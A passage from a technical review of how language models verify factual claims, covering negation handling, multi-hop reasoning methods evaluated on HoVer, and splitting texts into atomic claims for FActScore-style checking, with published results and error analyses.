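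Seo and colleagues also replaced some of the explicit negations with forms such as "fails to", "unlikely" and "incorrect", which makes their study the closest of these to an antonym test. The results are hard to interpret. They replaced negations in only about a tenth of the texts, or roughly 40 of the 400 in the question-answering set, yet Llama 3's accuracy on that set fell by 10 points. If the new wording alone caused that drop, nearly every replaced text must have gone from right to wrong. None of Qwen3's three scores changed. The study did not test double negation because the instructions to GPT-4o ruled it out.

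In 2026, Catalán Gris and Gerdes tested a much stronger model, GPT-5.2, in *On the difficulty of producing good linguistic lies*. They collected 235 true claims from research articles on syntax and made two false versions of each. The simple version added a negation, as in "In Warlpiri, intransitive verbs do not combine with an absolutive subject". The complex version contradicted the claim without using a negative word, in this case by changing "absolutive" to "ergative" in the original. GPT-5.2 had to call each claim true or false without being given any evidence.

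The type of contradiction made little difference. GPT-5.2 rejected 89% of simple negations and 92% of complex contradictions, and overall accuracy was 70.2% and 72.1%, respectively. Its main weakness was that it also rejected about 48% of the true claims.

GPT-5.2 was often inconsistent in the simple-negation test. It rejected 48.5% of the true claims and accepted 11% of their negations. Even if every negation it accepted was paired with a true claim it rejected, it must still have rejected both statements in at least 37.5% of the pairs.

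That probably has more to do with the task than with negation. The model could not answer that it didn't know, and a cautious model forced to choose may reject any technical claim it is unsure of. If "not enough evidence" had been an option, the model could have given that verdict for both claims and satisfied the formula. GPT-5.2 did better when it saw the true and false versions together and picked the more accurate one. Tests that present claims in pairs may therefore overstate how well a verifier would judge them one at a time.

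### Open questions with "not" in them

Recent models have the highest failure rates on open questions. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (October 2026), Yoon, Lim and colleagues asked models pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model answered the original question correctly, they counted how often it gave the same answer to the negated one. The questions covered general facts, invented worlds and images.

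Models repeated their answer in 37% to 71% of cases. The rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5, which are recent commercial models but not the strongest of late 2026. Larger models did better within the Gemma 3 family, repeating their answer 61% of the time at 4 billion parameters, 53% at 12 billion and 37% at 27 billion.

Supplying text didn't solve the problem. The SynthWorlds questions concern fictional people and places, so models have to find the answers in the documents provided. On these questions, GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer 68% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 65% of the time.

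Still, these rates are a poor estimate of how often the same models would misjudge a negated claim. People rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, and a model might assume the "not" is a mistake. An open question also requires the model to come up with an answer, such as Paris, while a verifier only has to choose from a short list of verdicts.

Confidence probably also affects claim verification differently from answer generation. Yoon and colleagues found that models repeated an answer more often when they were more confident in it. A strong association between Spain and Madrid may make it hard for a model to give any other city, but the same knowledge should make it easier to label the claim "Madrid is not the capital of Spain" as "refuted". GPT-5.2 wrongly accepted only 11% of simple negations, which fits this view, although the model and the subject were different.

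### How models process "not"

Two 2026 studies examined the internals of open models to find where they mishandle negation. Language models process text through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads move information between words, and a feed-forward network then transforms the vector for each word. The model predicts the next word from the vector at the last position in the text.

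*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on 648 pairs of prompts, such as "An animal that is an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". It compared the scores each model gave to two possible next words, one of which was right for each prompt. The models preferred the right word in 92% to 97% of the prompts without a negation, but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones. Adding "not" moved the scores in the right direction in at least 95% of pairs, so the models were responding to the negation, but often too weakly to change the answer.

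Zhou and colleagues traced the process in most detail in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers:

1. In the first few layers, attention heads copy information about "not" to the phrase it negates. By layer 4, the researchers could tell almost perfectly from that phrase's vector whether the prompt contained a negation.
2. Around layer 14, attention heads carry a combined meaning to the last position. For "not gas", for example, they promote "solid". In more than 80% of prompts, the middle layers promoted words related to the negated meaning. In more than 30%, they also suppressed words related to the original phrase.
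3. At roughly layers 17 to 25, feed-forward networks turn this meaning into specific answers, such as "metal" for something that is not a gas.
4. Meanwhile, attention heads around layer 17 promote words that commonly appear with the original phrase, such as "frog" with "amphibian". These heads work against the negation and often override it.

To test the last step, the researchers restricted the attention heads from a chosen layer onward to the current word and an uninformative marker at the start of the text, so the heads could no longer bring in information from elsewhere. Accuracy on negated prompts rose to between 64% and 69%, with Llama 3.1 going from 50.5% to 67.8% and Mistral 7B from 45.2% to 65.9%. Accuracy on prompts without negation changed little.

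This is good evidence that the later heads cause some of the errors. The size of the gain is less certain, because Zhou and colleagues tried every possible starting layer and reported the best result on the same prompts. About a third of the negated prompts still produced wrong answers, so the override can't be the only cause.

Yoon and colleagues offer another explanation, based mainly on Gemma 3 12B. They propose that "not" first affects the words that specify the type of answer, such as "the capital of", and that this effect then reaches the last position in the middle layers. There it shifts the model's internal state in roughly the same direction for every question. Subtracting this shift restored the original answer in up to 49% of cases.

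The shift weakens heads that retrieve the original answer and strengthens others that indicate the type of answer, such as a city. Some feed-forward neurons then promote a default answer of that type, but this default barely depends on which answer the model needs to exclude. If the model's default capital is Paris, it will do well on "What is not the capital of Spain?" and badly on the same question about France.

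The same changes occurred when the model wrongly repeated its answer, but they were smaller. One head's attention to the words that identify the answer, such as "Spain", fell from 36% to 9% in successful cases but only from 38% to 17% in failed ones. Doubling the changes in the selected neurons altered the answer in 41% of the failed cases.

Zhou and colleagues blame a separate mechanism that overrides the negation, while Yoon and colleagues think the correction itself is often too weak. Both could be true, and the two studies used different kinds of prompt. If these mechanisms also operate when a model judges claims, the resulting shortcut would come from words that often occur together in the model's general training text, rather than from the labels in a fact-checking dataset, as in FEVER. Zhou and colleagues found signs of this in OLMo 2, whose accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply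 early in training before partly recovering. However, neither study traced these mechanisms in a model larger than about 12 billion parameters or in one judging a claim against evidence.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedies change only the prompt. In the test by Ghosh and colleagues, an extra instruction raised GPT-4o's consistency from an already high 91% to 98%. Small models gained much less. In the hallucination study, adding chain of thought to a prompt with four solved examples raised Mistral's accuracy on the original texts from 52% to 70%, but its accuracy on the negated texts rose only from 51% to 52%. Seo and colleagues also inserted negated facts into Llama 3's stored knowledge, which slightly improved its results on negated texts but worsened them on one set of original texts.

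Training can do more, though some methods teach the model a new shortcut. Yoon and colleagues compared four ways of training Gemma 3 12B on negated questions. The table shows how often the model changed its answer on five question sets it had not trained on, how often the new answer was of the right type, and how varied its answers were (a low score means it kept repeating the same one).

| Training method | Changed its answer | Right type of answer | Variety |
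|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 97% | 80% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 87% | 99% | 39% |
| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | 99% | 53% | 84% |
| Unlikelihood training | 89% | 58% | 84% |
| ALiT | 85% | 98% | 76% |

Standard fine-tuning taught the model to repeat a few stock answers. On questions like those it had trained on, its variety score dropped from 91% to 8%. When a stock answer was the one it had to avoid, the model did worse than before training. The model often gave answers of the wrong type after DPO, which trains a model to prefer some answers to others, and after unlikelihood training, which penalises the original answer.

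ALiT, Yoon and colleagues' method, amplifies the change that "not" already makes to the model's scores until another answer scores highest. The more confident the model was in the original answer, the larger the margin ALiT requires. The average score on four general tests fell only slightly, from 78.0% to 77.7%. But ALiT was tested on open questions, so it may not improve verdicts by as much.

Ghosh and colleagues also fine-tuned models, using logical fact-checking queries, which made the models more consistent on complex claims. This task is closer to what a verifier does, although the claims still came from knowledge graphs rather than ordinary writing.

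Another approach checks the model's answers without changing the model. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) prompts the model for reasons, first assuming that a claim is true, then assuming that it is false. If the claim is that Sydney is the capital of Australia and the model has learned that the capital is Canberra, both sets of reasons should mention Canberra. A second model then scores each reason in one set against each reason in the other for contradictions. With five reasons in each set, checking a single claim requires 10 generated texts and 25 comparisons.

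A version that needs less computation would ask for verdicts on the claim and its negation, and accept them only if they were opposites. This would still double the number of queries and leave many claims undecided. In the GPT-5.2 test, it would have withheld a verdict on at least 37.5% of the true claims. It would also miss any error the verifier made consistently, such as accepting a false claim and rejecting its true negation.

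## Claims that need several steps of reasoning

A negated claim can be checked against the same evidence as the original. A multi-hop claim is harder to check because the verifier may not know what to search for next until it has found the first piece of evidence.

*Fact-Checking Complex Claims with Program-Guided Reasoning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses the example "Both James Cameron and the director of the film Interstellar were born in Canada". Checking it takes three facts: Cameron was born in Canada, Christopher Nolan directed *Interstellar*, and Nolan was born in England. The claim is therefore false. It doesn't name Nolan, so a search for its words could easily miss his birthplace.

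### Four ways to check the claim

The simplest method is to give a model the claim, with or without evidence, and ask for a verdict. The output is a single word, so nobody can see which facts the model used. A model would still give the correct verdict, "refuted", if it relied on the false premise that Cameron was American and used no information about Nolan.

A chain-of-thought prompt asks for reasoning or shows worked examples, so that the model writes a short argument before its verdict. In *Towards LLM-based Fact Verification on News Claims*, Zhang and Gao (2023) found that GPT-3.5 often left out part of the claim or invented facts in these arguments. Given the claim that Donald Trump had said he loves war, "including with nukes", the model ignored the nuclear part, made up speeches in which he praised war, and answered "true". Human fact-checkers had rated the claim half true. On RAWFC,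 a set of real claims checked by the website Snopes, chain of thought lowered GPT-3.5's F1 score from 48.5% to 44.4%.

ProgramFC, Pan and colleagues' method, separates planning from checking. Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code, reads 20 sample claims with their programs and then writes a program for the new claim. For the example, the program has four steps:

1. Verify that James Cameron was born in Canada.
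2. Ask who directed *Interstellar*.
3. Insert that name and verify that the person was born in Canada.
4. Return "true" only if steps 1 and 3 both did.

A smaller model, FLAN-T5, carries out the first three steps, and the last uses ordinary logic. The method produces a verdict and a plan that people can inspect, but it fails if the plan is wrong. One claim stated that a ghost town called Emery was near a certain city. The program asked which city was near Emery, then checked whether that city, rather than Emery itself, was near the one in the claim. Codex also struggled with claims whose steps are only implied, such as "Aristotle couldn't have used a laptop", which requires comparing two dates that the claim doesn't mention.

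The fourth method answers a series of smaller questions, and it has two main versions. *Explainable Claim Verification via Knowledge-Grounded Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang and Shu, 2023) presents one of them, FOLK. A model translates the claim into logical statements that must all be true for the claim to hold, such as Born(James Cameron, Canada) and Born(director of Interstellar, Canada). It writes a question for each statement, receives the top Google result as the answer, and returns a verdict with an explanation. If the model writes the second statement as above, a single search has to identify the director and find his birthplace, so a separate step to identify the director is still missing.

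HiSS, Zhang and Gao's method, splits the claim into parts and asks about each part one question at a time, so the answer "Christopher Nolan" can shape the next question. The model first states whether it is confident of each answer, and HiSS searches only if it isn't. This can fail when the model is confident and wrong, but that seems to have been uncommon. GPT-3.5 was confident on 690 of 934 questions, and searching every time would have raised its F1 score by only about one point.

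In samples of 40 wrong verdicts, Zhang and Gao found invented facts in 43% of the chain-of-thought cases and omissions in 60%. For HiSS, the figures were 5% and 13%. At least 82% of the HiSS errors therefore had some other cause, which Zhang and Gao do not identify.

### Results on HoVer

The standard test for these methods is HoVer, a dataset of 26,171 claims that need evidence from two to four Wikipedia articles. In *HoVer* (Jiang, Bordia and colleagues, 2020), annotators turned questions that needed two articles into claims, then lengthened some of the claims by replacing a name with a description from another article. For example, one two-hop claim is about a Ford Fusion that Patrick Carpentier drives in NASCAR races. The three-hop version replaces his name with "The Rookie of The Year in the 1997 CART season", so the verifier also needs the article on that season.

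HoVer has only two verdicts, supported and not supported, because annotators had trouble telling refuted claims from claims that lacked enough evidence. In a sample of 100 claims, another annotator's choice matched the majority label 63% of the time with three verdicts and 90% with two.

The table shows macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts. Random guessing would score about 50%. The first four rows come from Pan and colleagues' 2023 tests. *ReflectFact* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports the other three, including one for the paper's own method, which checks its work after each step.

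| Verifier | Evidence | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTaV3, fine-tuned mainly on other datasets | gold | 77.2% | 66.0% | 60.5% |
| FLAN-T5, direct verdict | gold | 73.7% | 65.7% | 58.1% |
| ProgramFC, vote of five programs | gold | 75.7% | 68.5% | 66.8% |
| ProgramFC, vote of five programs | search | 70.3% | 63.4% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3, direct verdict | gold | 76.1% | 74.5% | 59.7% |
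| GPT-4o-mini, direct verdict | gold | 76.7% | 73.1% | 68.9% |
| ReflectFact with GPT-4o-mini | gold | 83.3% | 76.9% | 73.7% |

Every verifier did worse on four-hop claims than on two-hop ones. Using programs raised FLAN-T5's score by only 2 points at two hops but by almost 9 at four. With programs, an 80-million-parameter FLAN-T5 did about as well on four-hop claims as an 11-billion-parameter version answering directly, so much of the benefit may come from compensating for a weak model. By 2026, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, outscored ProgramFC at every number of hops with a plain prompt.

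FOLK's results are less certain because Wang and Shu used only 100 claims from each dataset. With GPT-3.5 and a web search, FOLK scored 66% on two-hop claims, 55% on three-hop claims and 60% on four-hop claims, compared with 71%, 51% and 53% for ProgramFC. Even if each score were based on all 100 claims, the margin of error would be about 10 points either way, which is enough to explain why four-hop claims appear easier than three-hop ones.

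Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Multi-Hop Reasoning in Structural Causal Models via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, tested Qwen3-8B with a direct prompt and measured accuracies of 56%, 58% and 48%. In the ReflectFact tests, Qwen3 scored almost 20 points higher on two-hop claims. Accuracy and macro-F1 should be similar on a nearly balanced test set, so the difference probably comes from the prompts, the evidence or the model's settings.

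### How errors add up

Suppose a claim takes *n* steps to check, each step is right with probability *p*, and errors are independent. The chance that every step is right is

P(all steps right) = pⁿ

If each step has an independent 90% chance of being right, a two-step chain succeeds 81% of the time, a three-step chain 73% and a four-step chain 66%. For a four-step chain to succeed 90% of the time, each step would have to be right 97.4% of the time.

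The formula gives the chance that every step is right, but the verdict can be right even when a step is wrong. If a verifier wrongly decided that Steven Spielberg directed *Interstellar*, it would find that he was born in the United States and correctly answer "refuted". If it named Denis Villeneuve, who was born in Quebec, it would reach the wrong verdict.

Splitting a claim into parts that must all be true, as FOLK does, also makes a verifier more likely to reject true claims than to accept false ones. Suppose a claim has four separate parts and the verifier judges each one correctly 90% of the time. If all four are true, it has to judge every part correctly to accept the claim, which happens 66% of the time. If exactly one is false, it wrongly accepts the claim only when it misjudges that part and judges the other three correctly. The chance of this is 0.1 × 0.9³, or 7%, so it rejects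 the claim 93% of the time.

Errors are seldom independent, either. If one misread name causes several steps to fail, the chance that all steps succeed is higher than the formula predicts for the same *p*. Shared errors also make voting less useful. With gold evidence, ProgramFC scored 1 to 2.4 points higher when it took a majority vote of five programs instead of using one. When it had to search for evidence, voting lowered its four-hop score by 1.4 points. That could happen if all five programs missed the same document.

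A verifier can also correct its errors along the way. Suppose a check fixes a share *c* of wrong steps but spoils a share *f* of right ones. The chance that a step ends up right becomes

p′ = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)c

If *p* is 90% and *c* is 50%, a check that never changes a right answer to a wrong one makes *p*′ 95% and raises the success rate of a four-step chain from 66% to 81%. If the check makes 5% of right answers wrong, *p*′ is 90.5% and the chain succeeds only 67% of the time.

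ReflectFact's checks seem to help more than they hurt. After each reasoning step, the model looks for inconsistencies and redoes the step if it finds any. Without this check, the score fell by 2.7 points on two-hop claims and 3.8 on four-hop ones. If the check stops errors from spreading, it should help more on longer chains, as it did here.

GPT-4o-mini's scores also fall more slowly than the simple formula predicts. If the model guesses at random whenever it gets a step wrong, its expected accuracy is (1 + pⁿ)/2. If we treat macro-F1 as accuracy, the two-hop score of 76.7% implies that *p* is about 73%. The formula then predicts 64% on four-hop claims, but the actual score was 68.9%.

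### Finding documents and combining them

A verifier can fail because it misses a document it needs or because it draws the wrong conclusion from the right documents. In 2020, the search was the larger problem. Jiang and colleagues ran a keyword search for each supported claim and kept the top 100 articles. These included every necessary article for 80% of claims that needed two articles, 39% of those that needed three and 16% of those that needed four. Their full system both found evidence in every necessary article and gave the right verdict for only 15% of claims, compared with 81% for people.

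Searching after each step works better, because each answer can supply the next search term. In ProgramFC, this increased the share of relevant paragraphs found by 37% on four-hop claims, the largest gain in the test. Even so, when the system had to search for evidence instead of being given the gold evidence, it scored about 5 points lower on two- and three-hop claims and 9 points lower on four-hop ones.

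Better search can't fix errors in combining the evidence, and Liu and colleagues warn that it doesn't guarantee better verdicts on multi-hop claims. Wang and Shu separated reasoning from search by giving GPT-3.5 the same retrieved answers in different prompt formats. On four-hop claims, the model scored 45% with chain of thought and 60% with FOLK's logical statements. The sample was small, but differences in search results can't explain the gap.

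Planning is another source of failure. Pan and colleagues examined 100 wrong ProgramFC verdicts at each number of hops. The program was wrong in 29% of the two-hop failures, 38% of the three-hop ones and 77% of the four-hop ones. At two hops, the program was usually sound, but FLAN-T5 carried it out incorrectly.

Simplifying a claim can also remove the part that is false. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a model replaced "a 2017 American black comedy crime film" with the title *War Dogs*, which made the claim easier to check but removed the incorrect release year. Invented facts accounted for 82.5% of a sample of 40 errors from ReflectFact, even with gold evidence and repeated checks.

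### Reasoning models and search agents

The HoVer results from 2026 mostly use small or older models, so they don't show how well the strongest reasoning models handle four-hop claims. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) provides some indirect evidence. It tested models on claims from 14 datasets, including HoVer, after correcting labels and removing ambiguous cases. Two open models scored higher in versions that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs than in their plain versions. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 81.7% rather than 78.1%, and the 32-billion-parameter model scored 82.9% rather than 81.2%. OpenAI's o1 scored 85.4% without examples and had the highest score when models were given examples. MiniCheck, a fine-tuned verifier with 7 billion parameters, scored well below o1 on HoVer.

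These gains are modest, but many of the claims tested need only one step of reasoning. Also, 19 of the 300 HoVer claims in the sample were ambiguous, so their labels limit how high a score can meaningfully go.

Longer reasoning isn't always more accurate. When Bu and colleagues had a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model write out its steps, accuracy first rose with the number of steps and then fell. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) also reports that correct reasoning tends to be shorter than incorrect reasoning. Neither result proves that extra steps cause errors, because models may write more about harder problems.

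Reasoning models may be more prone than other models to inventing facts when they write at length. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) compared DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B with similar models not trained to reason. Both reasoning models made more unsupported statements on all six tests of long answers. A fact-checker's verdict is much shorter, but the reasoning before it can contain the same kind of error.

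Bu and colleagues report that Search-o1, a search agent that alternates searching and reasoning, was less accurate on HoVer than a direct verdict from retrieved evidence, even though deciding for itself what to look up and when to stop should suit an agent to multi-hop claims. Search-o1 scored 69%, 60% and 57% across the three claim lengths, compared with 73%, 62% and 60% for the direct verdict. Both sets of figures come from a GPT-3.5 setting, so they are weak evidence about agents built on current models.

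Some recent evaluations also restrict search too much to test an agent properly. In *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 16 models split complex claims into parts, but ran only one Google search per claim, with the whole claim as the query. The models saw only the title and snippet of the top result. For the example claim, even an excellent reasoner would have to rely on memory unless that one snippet gave both directors' birthplaces.

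The most recent results for a strong agent come from answering questions rather than judging claims. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested agents from six companies and grouped the questions by how many linked look-ups each was designed to need. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, including a harder setting that buried the evidence.

| Intended look-ups | Attempts per setting | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, buried |
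|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 27 | 92.6% | 77.8% |
| 4 | 51 | 76.5% | 74.5% |
| 5 | 21 | 66.7% | 66.7% |

All six agents answered every two-step question correctly in the clean setting, so two-step look-ups no longer seem to be much of an obstacle, but longer chains still are. The three-step result implies that each step is right about 97.5% of the time. At that rate, accuracy at five steps would be 88%, but it was 67%, so longer questions may be harder in ways other than length. However, the samples are small, and repeated attempts at the same question count separately. An agent checking a claim would also have only two or three verdicts to choose from, so it could sometimes reach the right one by luck after getting a step wrong.

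Newer methods train the agent on the whole process. *From Verdict to Process* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model for good intermediate steps as well as for the right verdict, because a reward for the verdict alone doesn't identify which step went wrong. *Veri-R1* (2025) also trains a verifier through reinforcement learning and holds out HoVer for testing, which makes it harder for the model to benefit from cues specific to that dataset.

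### Whether the reasoning explains the verdict

The methods differ in how far the visible steps determine the verdict. In ProgramFC, the verdict is a logical combination of earlier answers, so changing one of them can change the verdict, but FLAN-T5 doesn't show how it reached each answer. In chain of thought and FOLK, the same model writes the reasoning and chooses the verdict, and the verdict doesn't have to follow from the reasoning.

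In FOLK's main published example, the verdict was right but the explanation contained an error. The claim concerned a competition "inaugurated in July 2011", and the search result gave December 2011. The model correctly marked that part as false, but its closing explanation gave the date as December 2012.

Human ratings of an explanation can't show whether the model used it to reach its verdict. Wang and Shu's annotators preferred FOLK's explanations to those from chain of thought, and Zhang and Gao's judges thought HiSS covered the important points about as well as journalists did. These ratings measure whether an explanation is clear, complete and sound. A better test would change one step in the reasoning and check whether the verdict changed as it should.

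ReflectFact includes a partial check on whether answers come from the evidence. The model answers each question a second time without the evidence, and if the answer is the same, it has to answer again and quote a supporting passage. The two answers may match because the model's memory is correct, so a match doesn't prove that the model ignored the evidence. Removing this check lowered HoVer scores by 0.6 to 1.2 points.

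### Claims that need fewer steps than they seem to

A high score on multi-hop claims doesn't prove that a verifier followed every step. Jiang and colleagues trained a BERT model on HoVer claims without any evidence, and it was right 63.7% of the time. With gold evidence, a BERT model trained on HoVer reached 80%, 84% and 79% at two, three and four hops, with no steady decline. Its four-hop score is higher than GPT-4o-mini's later one, although BERT is a much weaker model. BERT's advantage may come partly from learning the annotators' standards and partly from shortcuts. When Pan and colleagues gave a BERT verifier only 20 HoVer examples, it scored 51% to 53%.

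Gold evidence can make a reasoning step unnecessary. In the three-hop claim about the Ford Fusion, the evidence may mention only one NASCAR driver, Patrick Carpentier, so a verifier could match him to the claim without checking who was rookie of the year in 1997. Adding articles about other drivers would make this shortcut less reliable. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work in which similar distractors lowered models' scores on multi-hop questions.

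False claims often take fewer steps to check than true ones. A verifier can reject the claim about the two directors once it finds that Nolan directed *Interstellar* and was born in England, without looking up Cameron. It has to check every part of a claim of this kind before accepting it.

Test designers can look for such gaps by removing evidence. *AgentHop* (2026), a set of questions about linked scientific papers, gave three models one paper at a time to see whether they could answer without the other. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) removed one necessary article's evidence from HoVer claims. A verifier that had learned "not enough evidence" only from placeholder text recognised none of these cases and called 43% of them supported. One trained on examples with a missing step recognised 76% and called 10% supported. No one checked by hand whether the remaining evidence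 was insufficient, so some "supported" verdicts may have been reasonable.

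## Splitting text into small claims before checking

The methods for multi-hop claims break one claim into steps, but a biography or a chatbot's answer contains dozens of claims. Usually some are true and others false, so a single verdict on the whole text isn't very informative. Fact-checking systems usually split the text into atomic claims, short statements each meant to contain one checkable fact, and check each one separately.

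### How FActScore works

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced the best-known version. One language model splits a text into atomic claims and another judges each claim against a trusted source, such as Wikipedia. The score is the share that the source supports:

FActScore = (atomic claims the source supports) ÷ (all atomic claims in the text)

Suppose a chatbot writes: "Peter Yates was an English director, born in 1929. He directed Bullitt and won an Academy Award for it." A model might split this into five claims:

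1. Peter Yates was English. (supported)
2. Peter Yates was a director. (supported)
3. Peter Yates was born in 1929. (supported)
4. Peter Yates directed *Bullitt*. (supported)
5. Peter Yates won an Academy Award for *Bullitt*. (not supported)

The score is 4 ÷ 5, or 80%. If the model had kept "Peter Yates was an English director" as one claim, the same text would have scored 3 ÷ 4, or 75%. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that the score depends on the number of claims in this way.

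In 2023, human annotators used the method on biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. Each biography contained 26 to 41 claims on average and cost about $4 to check, so Min and colleagues also automated the checking. The best automatic method for each chatbot came within 2 points of the human score, but wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims can cancel out in a total. ChatGPT judged single claims more accurately than the smaller model they tried, yet it overestimated the score of its own biographies (65% instead of 58%) because it mostly erred by accepting unsupported claims.

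Later systems changed individual parts. SAFE searches Google instead of Wikipedia, VeriScore extracts only checkable claims, and *OpenFActScore* (2025) uses open models.

FActScore treats all claims as equally important and ignores omissions. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that describes her exclusion from the succession but never explains how she became queen. The biography scores high because the claims it does make are accurate. Min and colleagues also warn that the score may not suit human writing that is meant to deceive, which fact-checkers often have to judge.

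### Errors in the split

*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) examines cases where a verifier judged a whole text correctly but got it wrong after the text was split into claims. One text stated that France had cancelled the visas of 183 Pakistani citizens and deported 118 people because Imran Khan had criticised President Macron. The split kept the cancellations and deportations but dropped the supposed reason, so a verifier could check both claims without considering whether Khan's criticism had caused either.

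Splitting can drop qualifiers and make a true claim look false. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example of a podcast about electric vehicles on which John Smith supports government regulations. If the split produces only "John Smith supports government regulations", a search might find that he opposes healthcare regulation, and the verifier might call the claim false.

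Splitting also separates pronouns from the names they refer to. For example, if the model replaces "he" with "Yates" when splitting the sentence "Peter Yates directed Steve McQueen in Bullitt, and he did some of the driving himself," it turns a true statement about McQueen into a false one about Yates. Leaving the reference vague is also a problem. One split of a sentence about tuberculosis produced the claim that "the bacterium" was discovered in 1882, without naming it.

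Splitting a text can cause one fact to be counted twice. For example, a text about the Sukhoi Su-57 fighter jet was split into three claims: its development had faced challenges, the challenges included delays, and the challenges included budget constraints. Evidence of delays supports the first claim as well as the second, so it raises the score twice.

In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, the model invented content while splitting a text. The text falsely stated that Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal had founded the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. The split contained four claims that they had *not* founded these institutions. Because the model had corrected the mistake, a verifier would find every claim true and could accept the false text.

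Such errors may be uncommon in ordinary text. *VetScore* (2026), which presents a system for checking long answers about veterinary medicine, reports a manual review of 120 splits from answers that were not written to confuse the system. Eleven had problems, mostly minor, and none contained invented claims or omissions. Correcting the faulty splits changed their scores by an average of 0.07.

### Measuring the quality of a split

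Metropolitansky and Larson measure three properties:

- **Entailment:** if the original text is true, every extracted claim must be true.
- **Coverage:** the claims should include all the checkable details and leave out opinions. For "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes", a good split keeps both numbers and drops "iconic".
- **Decontextualization:** a claim should contain enough context for the verifier to reach the right verdict.

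The last property is hard to judge by reading a claim, so they test its effect. A model rewrites the claim with as much context as possible, the system searches for evidence on each version separately, and a verifier judges both. Missing context matters if the verdicts differ, or if the verifier accepts the short version based on the wrong evidence. A search for "Miller has been described as an architect" might find a John Miller who designs buildings, when the original sentence called Stephen Miller the architect of Trump's immigration policies.

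"Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims" introduces a method called Claimify and compares it with three others on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. Claimify first removes opinions, then looks for ambiguity. It extracts no claims from a sentence if the context doesn't settle what the sentence means. All four methods used GPT-4o.

| Method | Claims entailed by the text | Checkable details kept | Uncheckable details left out | No harm from missing context |
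|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 80.6% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% | 78.4% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% | 78.2% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% | 78.3% |

VeriScore's claims were almost always faithful, but it missed nearly half of the checkable details. An attacker could exploit this, because a false detail that never becomes a claim is never checked. Every method still left out context, which changed the verdict on 11.5% to 13% of claims when the system used Google, and in another 8% to 10% of cases the verdict rested on evidence that didn't support the fuller claim.

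GPT-4o also did most of the grading, so it may have missed the kinds of errors it tends to make itself. Metropolitansky and Larson checked samples by hand and mostly agreed with its grades, including on 75 of 80 entailment judgments.

### When splitting helps

Even a faithful split doesn't guarantee better verdicts. Hu and colleagues compared verdicts on whole texts with verdicts on the same texts split by GPT-4o-mini. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of a verifier's accuracy on supported and unsupported texts, so guessing would score 50%. AlignScore is a small fine-tuned verifier.

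| Texts | Verifier | Whole text | VeriScore's split | FActScore's split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims from Wikipedia | AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.9% |
| Claims from Wikipedia | MiniCheck 7B | 80.0% | 74.7% | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT answers | MiniCheck 7B | 56.8% | 59.0% | 56.3% |
| ChatGPT answers | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 57.9% |
| Long Bing Chat answers | MiniCheck 7B | 52.2% | 56.9% | 50.7% |
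| Long Bing Chat answers | GPT-4o-mini | 54.6% | 54.2% | 49.6% |

Hu and colleagues explain the pattern as a trade-off. Atomic claims are easier to judge, but splitting adds errors of its own and requires more searches, each of which can return misleading evidence. In slightly simplified notation,

gain = A(part) × (1 − E) − A(whole) × (1 − e)

where A is the verifier's accuracy, E is the chance of an error from the split or its many searches, and e is the chance of an error from a single search on the whole text. Suppose E is 15% and e is 5%. A weak verifier that is right about 60% of whole texts and 80% of parts gains 11 points from splitting. A strong one that is right about 85% of whole texts and 90% of parts loses about 4 points. Hu and colleagues didn't measure E or e, so the formula is more of an explanation than a tested prediction.

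The best number of parts to split a text into depends on how many claims it contains. In a test on texts that combined one to nine claims, GPT-4o split each text into a fixed number of parts. Splitting a single claim into nine parts lowered the F1 score from 0.94 to 0.85. For texts of nine claims, F1 rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six parts, then fell back to 0.62 with nine.

Better splitting can avoid some of the loss. When a model corrected the errors it found in FActScore's splits of the ChatGPT answers, GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy rose from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly above its result on whole texts. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) trains a small model to choose how finely to split text for a given verifier, because FActScore's level of detail isn't always best.

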